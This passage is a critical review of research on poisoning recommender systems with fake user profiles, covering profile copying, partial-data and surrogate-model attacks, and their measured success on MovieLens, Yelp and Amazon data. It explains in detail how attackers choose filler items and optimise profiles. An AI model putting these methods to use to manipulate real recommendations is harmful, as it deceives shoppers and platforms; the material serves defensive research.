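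This undermines the argument from public data less than the researchers' conclusion suggests, because some of the failures have little to do with missing data. On BookCrossing, the attacks apparently failed even with the full table. The random attack needs little more than summary statistics, which a small sample gives quite accurately, so a better crawl could hardly improve it. In most modern papers, the attacker needs the data to train a surrogate and optimise fake profiles on it, but none of the five attacks does this.

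The crawls were also short. On the Netflix data, 0.5% of the pages is about 2,500, and on FilmTrust it is only 18. Aiolli and colleagues expected real crawls to cover a much smaller share of a large service. They may be right, but a more patient attacker could collect more data than theirs did.

They also checked whether standard statistics could identify the fake users. On MovieLens-1M, the statistics flagged between 84% and 100% of the profiles from the random, average and bandwagon attacks, but at most 10% of those from the sampling attack. Fake profiles copied from real people's histories are hard to detect, whether the histories come from the target service or from somewhere else.

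### Copying profiles from another service

*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* introduced CopyAttack, which copies real user profiles from a related service to create fake users on the target service. The attacker needs no interaction data from the target if the two services have items in common.

The attack first selects a user of the source service whose history includes the target item. It then cuts the history down to a window around that item, since long profiles take more effort to recreate and contain irrelevant items. Finally, it adds the profile to the target service. After every three profiles, it checks the recommendations shown to 50 other accounts that the attacker controls. The more of these accounts are recommended the target item, the more likely the attack is to make similar choices next time.

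The experiments used two pairs of film services. In the first, the target was MovieLens-10M, with 19,267 users and 6,984 films, and the profiles came from Flixster, which had 5,815 of the same films. In the second, the target was MovieLens-20M, with 38,087 users and 8,325 films, and the profiles came from Netflix, which had 5,193 of the same films. The attacker copied at most 30 profiles to promote films with fewer than ten interactions each. Including the 50 observing accounts, the attacker used at most 80 accounts, equal to about 0.4% of the users in MovieLens-10M and 0.2% in MovieLens-20M.

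| Profiles copied (HR@20) | Flixster to MovieLens-10M | Netflix to MovieLens-20M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| Random profiles | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Random profiles that include the target item | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| The same, cut to 70% of their length | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| CopyAttack | 26.0% | 27.0% |

These hit ratios are not comparable with most others because, to save time, the researchers ranked the test item against 100 randomly chosen items instead of the full catalogue. They appear to have done the same for the attacks. An item placed at random would reach the top 20 of 101 about 20% of the time, so CopyAttack seems to have lifted obscure films from near the bottom of the ranking to slightly better than average. That is a real effect, but much smaller than getting the films recommended to a quarter of users. The researchers also kept the trained model fixed during the attack, so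 the results don't show what happens after retraining.

The copied profiles may still stand out. People who have watched an obscure film tend to have watched many others, and even after being shortened, CopyAttack's profiles averaged 695 films in the Flixster experiment, compared with 23 interactions for the average MovieLens-10M user. The paper measures how well the attack promotes items but doesn't run a detector, so it is unclear whether such accounts would pass as ordinary customers.

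Zeng and colleagues object that CopyAttack works only if the two services share items. The table supports them, because copying random profiles achieved almost nothing. Nearly all of the effect therefore depended on finding source-service users who had already interacted with the target item. CopyAttack's developers acknowledge this and leave attacks on items missing from the source service to future work. Two film services may share most of their catalogues, but a seller's own-brand product may not exist anywhere else. The sampling attack avoids this problem by adding the target item to a copied profile, which makes the profile partly fake.

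Borrowing also requires the attacker to obtain data from another service. The attacker in these experiments had 4.7 million interactions from Flixster or 63 million from Netflix. A rival company has such data about its own customers, but an ordinary seller would have to get it from an old data release or another crawl.

*Adversarial Attacks for Black-Box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-Domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) extends the method as CopyAttack+. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the source service and practises the attack there, which provides guidance before the target gives any feedback and supplements that feedback later. Practice can help the attacker choose better profiles, but the source service still has no histories that include an item it has never carried.

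### Borrowing patterns when no items match

Zeng and colleagues tried to remove the need for shared items. Their attack, PC-Attack, trains a neural network on a public dataset from another service to recognise general patterns in how users and items connect, without using names or identities. It then applies the network to up to 10% of the target service's interactions, collected by starting from a popular item and adding some of its buyers and other things they bought. The attacker also needs to know who has interacted with the target item and roughly how many users and items the service has.

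They trained the network on Yelp data and attacked seven kinds of recommender on each of three other datasets, with 50 fake users each time. In 8 of these 21 tests, PC-Attack had a higher hit ratio than all seven rival attacks, which had the complete target data. (Two of the rivals have identical figures in all 21 tests, which suggests a copying error.) PC-Attack was not always close to the best attack in the other 13 tests, although Zeng and colleagues say it was. Against a neural recommender trained on Amazon ratings of tools, it put the promoted item in the top 50 for 20% of users, while a simple bandwagon attack did so for 90%.

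It is also unclear how much the borrowed data contributed. When Zeng and colleagues attacked FilmTrust after training on data from Yelp, car accessories or tools, the hit ratios for each recommender differed by no more than five percentage points. They take this as evidence that different services share the same patterns, but the results would also be similar if the source data hardly mattered and the attack relied mostly on the piece of target data. Testing a network with no training on another service would have helped to separate the two explanations. Mao and colleagues are more cautious and warn that data from an unrelated platform may match the target less well.

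Obtaining even part of the target data is a large requirement in any case. In a dataset the size of Netflix's, 10% would be ten million ratings. Zeng and colleagues repeat the original argument from public data on a smaller scale, reasoning that shops display their popular products, product pages identify buyers, and a buyer's profile may list other purchases.

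## How attack success changes with the share of data known

Researchers have tested how much attacks depend on data by withholding part of a dataset from a simulated attacker and measuring the attack again. Hiding most of a service's interactions would be a strong defense if attacks weakened in proportion to the data behind them, but it would protect the service very little if a small sample worked almost as well as the full dataset. An early comparison, from 2004, tested two attackers who saw no individual ratings and differed only in which summary statistics they had.

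### What item averages were worth in 2004

Lam and Riedl compared the random attack with the average attack on 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. The random attack needed only the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset, which were 3.6 and 1.1. The average attack also needed each film's mean, about 3,400 more numbers. These means were easy to get, because MovieLens showed them to its users and the Internet Movie Database published similar ones.

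Knowing films' average ratings helps an attacker against a recommender that predicts a person's rating from the 20 most similar people who rated the film. Most people rate widely admired films above widely disliked ones, so a fake user who does the same will correlate a little with nearly everybody. Random ratings correlate with any given person's ratings only by chance. Lam and Riedl also had each fake user rate every film, because the recommender gives less weight to similarity based on few shared films. They admit that a service could easily spot accounts with so many ratings.

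They promoted 22 films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and counted how many appeared in the average user's top 40. The table converts their percentage increases into numbers of films.

| Target films in the average top 40 (Lam and Riedl) | No attack | 25 fake users | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based recommender, random attack | 0.57 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| User-based recommender, average attack | 0.57 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
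| Item-based recommender, random attack | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Item-based recommender, average attack | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Against the user-based recommender, an attacker who knew the item averages did as well with 50 fake users as one without them did with 100. Knowing the averages helped most when the attacker had few accounts, adding 3.3 films with 25 fake users and 1.5 with 100. Fang and colleagues' Yelp results were similar, with optimised filler items helping most at the smallest attack size.

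The averages were much less useful against the item-based recommender, which compares films instead of people. With 100 fake users, the attack using averages raised the target films' predicted ratings by 0.47 points, compared with 0.07 for the random attack, but it put fewer target films into the top 40 than the random attack did. A film whose predicted rating rises from 2 to 3 is still rated far too low to be recommended.

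Demotion worked only when the attacker knew the averages. When 100 fake users gave the target films the lowest rating, the average attack cut the films' appearances in item-based lists by 71%. The random attack increased them by 333%, which Lam and Riedl could not explain. Both changes were from a baseline of only 0.24 films per list, so few users would have noticed either.

### Why popular items survive sampling

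An attacker with part of the ratings can estimate item averages and see which people chose which items. The quality of this information depends on how often each item appears in the sample.

If an attacker gets a random 30% of a service's interactions, an item with n interactions will appear in the sample 0.3n times on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.3 × 0.7). For an item with 1,000 interactions, that is about 300, give or take 15. Dividing the sample count by 0.3 gives an estimate of the item's true popularity that is usually within 5%, so a bestseller list made from the sample would look much like the real one.

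An attacker who sees 30% of the data will see an average of 1.5 interactions for an item that has five, with a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing none. Otherwise, the attacker will see one, two or perhaps three, and scaling up gives an estimate of 3, 7 or 10. Average ratings are also less accurate when the attacker sees only a few. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the mean of 300 ratings is typically off by about 0.06 points, while the mean of two is off by about 0.8.

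A sample loses links between items faster than it loses items. As with public reviews, the two shares multiply, so if 100 people chose both of two items, the sample shows both choices for about nine of them (100 × 0.3 × 0.3). If only five people chose both, there is a 62% chance that the sample shows both choices for none of them. Collaborative filtering learns from these links, so a surrogate trained on the sample will place popular items roughly where the target recommender does, but its vectors for rare items will depend on a handful of records.

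This suits an attacker quite well, because the attacker can use only popular items as filler. The target item is harder to change. A seller at least knows how many people bought its own product, though not what else they bought.

### Losing 70% of the ratings

In 2021, Huang and colleagues ran the test that later papers could most easily cite as evidence that attacks can work with partial data. They attacked NeuMF, a recommender that combines matrix factorisation with a small neural network, using the MovieLens-1M dataset. They added fake users equal to 5% of the 6,040 genuine ones, and each fake user rated the target film and 30 filler films.

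The attacker knows the design of NeuMF and trains a copy of it on whatever ratings are available. The attacker then trains the copy further, with a loss that also rewards ranking the target film highly for many users. The altered copy is meant to resemble the target recommender after a successful attack. The attacker then gives each fake user the 30 films that the altered copy scores highest for that user. After choosing a film, the attacker multiplies its score by 0.8 for later fake users, so the profiles don't all contain the same films.

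In separate tests, Huang and colleagues gave the attacker 30% of the ratings, spread across all users, or every rating from 30% of the users. The table also includes the bandwagon attack and Li and colleagues' attack on matrix factorisation.

| HR@10 on MovieLens-1M (Huang and colleagues) | All data | 30% of ratings | 30% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Random attack | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.69% |
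| Bandwagon attack | 0.80% | 0.60% | 0.57% |
| Matrix factorisation attack | 0.60% | 0.40% | 0.35% |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.99% | 0.92% | 0.91% |

When the attacker knew 30% of the ratings, the new attack's hit ratio fell from 0.0099 to 0.0092, a difference of about four people. After subtracting the 0.17% who would have seen the film anyway, the attack kept 91% of its effect. The bandwagon attack kept 68%, and the matrix factorisation attack kept just over half. The random attack lost nothing because it never used the data to choose films. With 30% of the ratings, it outperformed both the bandwagon and matrix factorisation attacks, so optimising on a poor sample can be worse than ignoring it.

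Some of these differences are probably noise. The bandwagon attack takes only three of its 30 filler films from the most popular tenth of the catalogue and picks the rest at random, so it is nearly the same as the random attack. Losing data probably doesn't explain why it goes from clearly above the random attack to clearly below it. Huang and colleagues averaged over 30 training runs because NeuMF gives unstable results, but they used only five target films of each type on this dataset.

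The finding that the new attack lost little is easier to believe because 30% of MovieLens-1M is still about 300,000 ratings, or on average 50 per user and 81 per film. The attack was also fairly weak to begin with. About 300 fake accounts raised the number of people who saw the target film from around 10 to around 60. The partial-data test used target films drawn at random from the catalogue, so it doesn't show what happens to rarely rated films, for which having only a sample should matter most. Huang and colleagues tested those films separately, with full data.

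### Starting from the target item

A random sample includes records from all over the catalogue, most of which have nothing to do with the target item. In 2020, Fang and colleagues instead had the attacker's knowledge spread outward from the target. They treated the ratings as a network linking each user to the items they had rated. The attacker first sees the users who rated the target, then the other items those users rated, then the other users who rated those items, and so on until the data reaches a set size.

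This kind of knowledge grows quickly. In the Yelp data, the average business had 20 ratings and the average user had rated 44 businesses. An attacker who starts from an average target learns of about 20 users in the first step and up to 860 other businesses in the second. Amazon's digital music data was much sparser, with about six ratings per item and ten per user, so the second step reveals at most about 50 other items.

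With fake users equal to 3% of genuine ones, the attack put the target item in more people's top ten on both datasets as the attacker saw more ratings. It also outperformed the stronger of Li and colleagues' two attacks when given the same partial data. The attacker knew that the recommender used matrix factorisation but not that its vectors had length 64. Guessing a different length made little difference.

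Data close to the target item is more useful to an attacker than the same amount of data chosen at random. How far a fake rating moves an item's vector depends on who else has rated that item, as in the formula from Li and colleagues' attack. An attacker who collects data outward from the target item knows all of its raters after one step. If the item had five raters, an attacker with a random 30% of all ratings would see one or two of them.

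Another experiment by Fang and colleagues supports the idea that some records matter much more than others. Their attack estimates, for each user, how much the target's predicted ratings would change without that user's ratings. It then designs the fake profiles around the 400 most influential users rather than all users. The table compares this with two alternatives and with an older attack that picks filler items at random.

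| HR@10 with 3% fake users (Fang and colleagues) | Yelp | Amazon music |
|---|---|---|
| Random filler items | 49.2% | 36.8% |
| Profiles designed around 400 random users | 49.2% | 35.1% |
| Profiles designed around all users | 53.2% | 40.2% |
| Profiles designed around the 400 most influential users | 54.3% | 41.7% |

On Yelp, designing the attack for 400 well-chosen users, 3.5% of the total, worked slightly better than designing it for everyone. Choosing the 400 at random removed all the benefit of optimising. The attacker needed the full table to find the right 400, so this isn't a test of partial data, but it shows why two samples of the same size could differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker.

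### Deciding which records to trust

Zhang and colleagues designed the RAPU attack in 2021 for data with both gaps and false entries. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture and uses matrix factorisation as a surrogate.

The main version, RAPU-G, adds a statistical model of how the attacker's table came to look as it does:

1. Every user has a keeping ratio κᵤ, the share of their records that the platform left in, and a genuine ratio γᵤ, the share that it left unaltered. Every item has its own ratios, κᵢ and γᵢ. The attacker knows none of these and starts them all at 0.8.
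2. The record for user u and item i survives with probability K = (κᵤ + κᵢ)/2. If it doesn't survive, the attacker sees a blank.
3. A surviving record is genuine with probability Γ = (γᵤ + γᵢ)/2. A genuine record should be close to the surrogate's prediction, r̂. An altered one should be close to the average of the whole table, r̄.

The attacker then works backwards from the table. Let N(x; m) be the height at x of a bell curve centred on m, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that a recorded click is genuine is

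Γ·N(1; r̂) / [Γ·N(1; r̂) + (1 − Γ)·N(1; r̄)]

and the probability that a blank is a real, unaltered blank is

K·Γ·N(0; r̂) / [K·Γ·N(0; r̂) + K·(1 − Γ)·N(0; r̄) + (1 − K)]

These probabilities serve as weights when the surrogate trains. At the starting values, with an average r̄ of 0.06 (about the share of filled cells in MovieLens-100k), a click that the surrogate predicted at 0.9 gets a weight of 99.8%, and one predicted at 0 gets 68%. A blank predicted at 0.1 gets 66%, but one predicted at 0.9 gets only 2%, because the platform has probably removed or altered something there. At this stage, the model discounts suspicious blanks much more than suspicious clicks.

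Next, the attacker updates the ratios. A user's new keeping ratio is the average probability, across all items, that the record survived, and the other ratios are calculated the same way. If many of a person's clicks look implausible, that person's genuine ratio falls, and their other clicks also lose weight. The attacker retrains the surrogate with the new weights and repeats the process. After that, the attacker adjusts the fake profiles to promote the target items, then starts the next round.

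This is somewhat circular, because the surrogate's predictions determine which records to trust, and those records determine the next predictions. A real user's records may look tampered with if their tastes are unusual. Such mistakes probably matter less to an attacker, who wants to reach many typical users, than to the service.

A faster version, RAPU-R, omits the statistical model. It works out which way the target's vector has to move, then finds the items that would give a fake user a vector that can pull it that way. It searches only the most popular 10% of items, on the grounds that, as in the sampling example, these keep enough records for the surrogate to place them accurately.

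Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with 90% of the genuine records plus false ones equal to 10% of the original data. For MovieLens-100k, that means about 90,000 real interactions and 10,000 invented ones. They created each false record by picking an item at random from those the user had not clicked, so obscure and famous films each receive about six false records. For a film with 300 genuine clicks, the attacker would see about 270 real clicks and six false ones, but for a film with five, the attacker would see four or five real clicks and about six false ones, so most of the data on that film would be wrong.

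The table covers three types of recommender. NCF is a neural-network version of matrix factorisation, and LightGCN passes information along the network of users and items. RevAdv is an attack from 2020 that optimises fake profiles without accounting for gaps or errors in the data. A user counts as reached if any of five target items appears in their top 50, so the figures are much higher than HR@10 for a single item would be.

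| HR@50 with 3% fake users (Zhang and colleagues) | MovieLens, matrix factorisation | MovieLens, NCF | MovieLens, LightGCN | Amazon video, matrix factorisation | Amazon video, NCF | Amazon video, LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.4% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Random attack | 6.7% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| RevAdv | 7.8% | 18.4% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
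| RAPU-R | 9.5% | 17.2% | 9.1% | 12.1% | 13.6% | 26.4% |
| RAPU-G | 9.5% | 18.6% | 11.4% | 14.8% | 17.4% | 39.3% |

RAPU-G outperformed RevAdv every time, by 0.2 to 12 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from RAPU-G shifting its fake profiles towards popular items, rather than from how it decides which records to trust. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects. It shows which attack works best with flawed data, but it doesn't show how much the flaws reduce attack success because it has no row for an attacker with complete and accurate data.

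Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by varying how many MovieLens records were removed or altered. RAPU-G stayed ahead of RevAdv as they removed more records. Against NCF and LightGCN, RAPU-G's success hardly changed, while RevAdv's declined. They tested altered records against matrix factorisation only. Once 20% of records were altered, RevAdv did no better than much simpler attacks, but RAPU-G kept a clear lead. RAPU-R also did well with 15% to 20% altered.

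Adding false records therefore looks like a promising defence for a platform, at least against attackers who don't check for them. But the platform would be publishing false information about what its customers did, and on a site with public reviews those customers would notice.

Even RAPU-G did little to promote obscure items. Against matrix factorisation on MovieLens, it raised the hit ratio from 4.6% to 8.2% for films of middling popularity, but only from 0% to 0.4% for the least popular fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the vectors of obscure films lie further from those of ordinary users. Lam and Riedl found the opposite in 2004 for their user-based recommender, where the least popular films gained most. The difficulty of promoting a rare item seems to depend on the recommender, and perhaps on how many filler items the fake users rate.

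### Why 30% in one study isn't 30% in another

These results can't easily be combined in one graph of attack success against the share of data known, because each study removed data differently. The next table shows what the attacker would have left in each case, assuming that the researchers drew ratings and users at random. The example uses a target item with five genuine raters, and two other items that the same 100 people have rated.

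| What the attacker has | Raters of the target that the attacker sees | Shared raters of the other two items |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of ratings (Huang and colleagues) | 1.5 on average, 17% chance of none | 9 |
| All ratings by 30% of users (Huang and colleagues) | 1.5 on average, 17% chance of none | 30 |
| Everything near the target (Fang and colleagues) | all 5 | up to 100, depending on how close they are |
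| 90% of records plus false ones (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.5 on average, plus about 6 false ones on MovieLens | 81, plus a few false ones |

The first two rows contain the same number of ratings, but sampling whole users preserves three times as many links between items. It also leaves the similarity between two items unchanged on average, because the number of shared raters and the two items' totals shrink by the same factor. Sampling 30% of the ratings individually shrinks the similarity to 30% of its true value. The choice of sample made almost no difference to Huang and colleagues' own attack (0.92% against 0.91%). MovieLens-1M may be so dense that keeping nine of every 100 shared raters is enough. The two kinds of sample could give quite different results in a large shop, where many pairs of products have only a few buyers in common.

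A real attacker's data may not resemble any of these. A crawler that started from the target and read product pages and reviewers' profiles would collect data most like Fang and colleagues' sample. A leaked extract of a customer database might contain all the ratings of some users. A leak or crawl seems unlikely to yield a random 30% of everybody's ratings, although that is the easiest case to simulate.

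The size of the full dataset also matters. With 30% of MovieLens-1M, Huang and colleagues' attacker had three times as many ratings as Zhang and colleagues' attacker would have had with all of MovieLens-100k. Huang and colleagues' attacker also knew the exact design of the target model, and Fang and colleagues' attacker knew its type, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker knew neither. Missing data might reduce attack success more when the attacker also has to guess the model.

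### Half the data, and a tenth

Most recent papers test only one level of access. Mao and colleagues (2025) train their surrogate on a fixed part of the data, and the attacker in *AlignPoison* (2026) has no genuine histories. Neither paper shows how attack success changes as the attacker knows more of the data.

One exception from 2025 is *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, which introduced an attack called RAGAN. Its fake users post ratings along with reviews written by a language model. The experiment compared an attacker who had half of the interaction data with one who had all of it, and the number of fake users was 3% of the number of genuine users. RAGAN's surrogate is DeepCoNN++, which, like DeepCoNN, is a recommender that takes reviews as input.

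| HR@10 for RAGAN | Amazon instruments, half the data | Amazon instruments, all | Yelp, half the data | Yelp, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 57.8% | 63.1% | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| NCF | 39.0% | 42.1% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| LightGCN | 22.0% | 25.7% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| DeepCoNN | 52.1% | 56.2% | 23.8% | 26.0% |
| DeepCoNN++ | 71.6% | 74.4% | 42.7% | 45.0% |

The attack lost between 4% and 14% of its hit ratio when the attacker had only half the data. The losses were largest against LightGCN and otherwise showed little pattern. These datasets are tiny. The Amazon one has 10,261 reviews by 1,429 people, so half of it is fewer than four reviews per person on average. This makes the result more surprising than that of Huang and colleagues, whose attacker still had 50 ratings per user.

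The attack method mattered more than whether the attacker had all the data or half of it. In all ten comparisons, RAGAN's hit ratio fell further when the experimenters kept all the data but stopped showing the language model well-chosen examples of real reviews than when they halved the data. RAGAN with half the data also outperformed every rival attack with all of it against the same recommenders. An assessment that assumes an old attack with full data could therefore underestimate a newer attack with much less. The attacker still had every item's title, description and picture, which may have made up for some of the missing interactions.

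Halving the data is a mild test, because an item with five interactions has only a 3% chance of being missing from a random half. In a random tenth, that chance is 59%, and the attacker would see both choices for, on average, only one of every 100 people who chose the same two items.

In 2020, Shahrasbi and colleagues at WalmartLabs gave a grey-box attacker part of the data and let some of its fake accounts browse normally to collect recommendations. The attacker used these recommendations to build an approximate copy of the recommender and find the items it recommended to the most people. It then imitated the browsing sessions in which those items appeared, replacing one of the other items with the target. When the attacker could see less than 10% of the data, the copy was close to random.

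With 10% of the data, the attack still did far better than random sessions, both on grocery orders from 206,000 Instacart customers and on Walmart's own data from 256,000 people viewing electronics. That fits the sampling argument, since an attacker who imitates sessions around the most recommended items needs to get only the most popular part of the catalogue right. Shahrasbi and colleagues were mainly interested in detecting attacks and didn't report how quickly success falls when the attacker knows less than 10%. Aiolli and colleagues' attacks on large datasets failed after crawls of 0.5% of the pages, but those attacks used older methods that gain little from extra data. An attacker without inside help would probably also know less than 10%, the range where the experiments provide the least evidence.

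## Attacking a model whose architecture is unknown

Some of the attackers described so far knew at least what type of model the target recommender used. An attacker who doesn't know this usually develops the attack on a surrogate model, trained as a stand-in for the target. The attack transfers if fake users designed on the surrogate also promote the target item on the real service.

*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the use of a surrogate model as prevalent and uses matrix factorisation as its own. The attacker has to guess the target's training objective as well as its model type, because the target's engineers may have changed the objective. The paper's surrogate therefore includes a penalty for fitting one group of users worse than another, in case the target has a similar one. Attackers usually train the surrogate on interaction data, although some use the target's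 own recommendations.

### Optimising fake users on a surrogate

An attacker can't judge fake users by testing them on a surrogate that has already finished training, because they work by changing what it learns. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, therefore write the problem as two optimisations, one nested inside the other. Let X be the table of real clicks, F the table of fake clicks, and θ the surrogate's parameters:

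Inner problem: θ*(F) = the θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(F, θ)

Outer problem: choose F to minimise L_attack(θ*(F))

The inner problem is ordinary training on the real and fake data together. The outer problem changes the fake data so that the trained surrogate ranks the target item T higher for genuine users. Tang and colleagues measure this with

L_attack = −Σᵤ log( exp(rᵤT) / Σᵢ exp(rᵤᵢ) )

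where rᵤᵢ is the surrogate's score for user u and item i. Suppose a shop has three items, and the surrogate gives a user's two other items scores of 2 and 1. If T scores 0, the fraction is 0.09 and this user adds 2.4 to the loss. If T's score rises to 2, the fraction is 0.42 and the user adds only 0.9.

The attacker cannot try every possible F, because 131 fake users and 14,000 items give about 2 to the power of 1.8 million possibilities. Instead, the attacker makes small changes to the fake data and retrains repeatedly, as in Li and colleagues' attack on matrix factorisation. A click is either present or absent, so the attacker treats each one as an adjustable number during the calculation and then rounds it to a click or a blank.

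The hard part is calculating the effect of each change, because a fake click influences every step of training. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks, including those of Li and colleagues and Fang and colleagues, used an approximation that ignored most of this influence. An exact calculation has to trace back through every training step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. On an artificial dataset of 900 real and 100 fake users, tracing back through all 100 steps gave the target item a hit ratio of 56.8% in users' top ten, compared with 36.8% when tracing back through only the last five. The attack was tested on the surrogate itself, so these figures show how well the optimisation works but not whether the attack transfers to other models.

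### Do models that fit the same data share weaknesses?

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual argument for transfer, which is that if two recommenders produce similar recommendations from the same data, fake users designed for one can attack the other. The toy shop example suggests why this might be true. When fake users click both A and T, an item-based recommender counts more users shared by the two items, and matrix factorisation moves T's vector towards those of people who like A. Both kinds of model become more likely to recommend T to A's customers, but the argument doesn't guarantee that they respond equally strongly.

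Tang and colleagues tested this on 13,100 users of Gowalla, a service where people recorded visits to places. They used a matrix factorisation surrogate to design 131 fake users, then trained six kinds of recommender on the real and fake users' data together. ItemAE and Mult-VAE are autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input into a short code and rebuild it. The input is each item's list of users for ItemAE and each user's list of items for Mult-VAE. CML ranks items by their distance from the user's vector instead of by a dot product. The accuracy column gives the share of users' held-out visits that each model ranked in its top 50 without an attack. The other columns give the share of users whose top 50 included at least one of five target places.

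| Target recommender (Tang and colleagues) | Accuracy | Popular targets, no attack | Popular targets, attack | Unpopular targets, no attack | Unpopular targets, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 28.9% | 10.1% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| ItemAE | 28.6% | 10.4% | 12.7% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| NCF | 28.8% | 11.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Mult-VAE | 29.1% | 9.6% | 16.8% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
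| CML | 28.7% | 11.6% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Item-based | 21.9% | 15.0% | 25.5% | 0.7% | 1.9% |

The attack transferred to every model, so they do share a weakness. But models with similar accuracy could differ in how vulnerable they were. NCF and Mult-VAE predicted genuine visits about equally well, yet for popular targets the attack raised NCF's hit ratio by less than one percentage point and Mult-VAE's by seven. Accuracy mostly measures how a model handles genuine data, so it is a poor predictor of how far a few extra clicks will move one item.

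The attack also did not always work best on the surrogate's own type. For popular targets, it had the largest effect on the item-based recommender, which has no learned vectors and fitted the data worst. It affected matrix factorisation most only for unpopular targets. However, when Tang and colleagues compared surrogates for attacking matrix factorisation and ItemAE, they found that the best surrogate for each was a model of the same type.

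How well the attacker optimised the attack also mattered. Attacks built on a matrix factorisation surrogate transferred much worse in most cases when they used the older shortcut than when they traced back through part of training. An attack can therefore fail on a new model because the attacker optimised it badly, even if the surrogate was a reasonable guess.

Some transfer tests involve more similar models. Huang and colleagues changed only the number of layers in the target's neural network. Their attack still worked, but the attacker had guessed everything else about the design correctly.

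### Practising on several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know which model to expect can train several. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues built an attack called LOKI around a local simulator that combines recommenders by weighted vote. With M models, an item's score is

score(i) = −(1/M) Σₘ wₘ × rankₘ(i)

If two equally weighted models rank an item third and ninth, its score is −6, ahead of an item they rank first and twentieth.

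LOKI attacks recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones, so each fake user needs a believable sequence of actions. A learning program builds the sequence one action at a time, each time choosing from a group of items, such as the targets, items the intended audience has already chosen, or a cluster of similar products. It gets a reward when the sequence is predicted to raise the targets' scores. To avoid retraining its simulated recommender after every attempt, LOKI uses an influence function, a formula that estimates how adding one record would change a trained model.

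Zhang and colleagues tested an attack called LOKI, in which the attacker could see every user's full history but didn't know the recommender's design or when the service retrained it. They used reviews of Amazon beauty products by 22,363 people and added about 670 fake users, or 3% of that number. They attacked BPR, a form of matrix factorisation that learns to rank chosen items above others, and FPMC, which also learns which items tend to follow each other. On average, the recommenders displayed the target items over eight times as often under LOKI as under the best simple attack.

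That is a large improvement on a very low baseline. Against FPMC, the display rate was 5.5% among the 20 people the attacker wanted to reach, or about one person. The experiment is also a weak test of transfer. Zhang and colleagues hid the target model's identity from the attacker, but they say the simulator combined all the methods, so it may have included a model of the same type as the target.

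### Optimising against the worst nearby model

Xie and colleagues argue that attackers who rely on a single surrogate can only hope that their attack will work on the target model. They tested Tang and colleagues' attack, which later papers call RevAdv, on MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation as the surrogate. Compared with no attack, it increased the top-ten hit ratio by 32% on matrix factorisation, 22% on LightGCN, 18% on SGL (a relative of LightGCN) and 16% on BPR. BPR is also a form of matrix factorisation, so changing only the training objective halved the increase.

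Xie and colleagues' method, Sharpness-Aware Poisoning, adds a third level to the optimisation:

choose F to minimise the largest value of L_attack(θ*(F) + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

After training the surrogate, the attacker finds the small change to its parameters that would weaken the attack most. The attacker then adjusts the fake data to work on the altered surrogate, trains a new surrogate, and repeats the process. Suppose one set of fake users has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate but 3.0 after a small change to its parameters, while another set has losses of 1.5 and 1.8. An ordinary attack would choose the first set because its loss on the unaltered surrogate is lower, but the new method would choose the second because its worst loss is lower.

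The extra step adds only about 4% to RevAdv's running time, and an attacker can add it to other attacks. The table shows its effect on RevAdv when there is one fake user for every 100 genuine users. A user counts as reached if any of five target items appears in their top 20 recommendations. SimGCL is another model related to LightGCN.

| HR@20 (Xie and colleagues) | MovieLens, no attack | MovieLens, RevAdv | MovieLens, with extra step | Gowalla, no attack | Gowalla, RevAdv | Gowalla, with extra step |
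|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 1.19% | 1.35% | 1.42% |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 1.45% | 1.60% | 1.89% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 0.99% | 1.65% | 2.13% |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 0.97% | 1.61% | 1.93% |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 1.10% | 1.44% | 1.62% |

On MovieLens, the extra step increased RevAdv's hit ratio by about 30% against BPR and LightGCN, by 15% to 17% against SGL and SimGCL, and by only 5% against a model of the surrogate's own type, which is within the variation between runs. This is what one would expect if the step helps mainly against unfamiliar models. Xie and colleagues also report gains of 48% for BPR and 27% for matrix factorisation, but those compare the attack with no attack.

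The Gowalla results fit less well with the claim that a mismatch always weakens an attack. Even plain RevAdv increased the hit ratio there by about two-thirds on LightGCN and SGL, but by only 13% on a model of the same type as the surrogate. LightGCN is not reliably harder to attack, although *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* found it more robust than NCF and matrix factorisation, and suggested that its graph-based design might be the reason.

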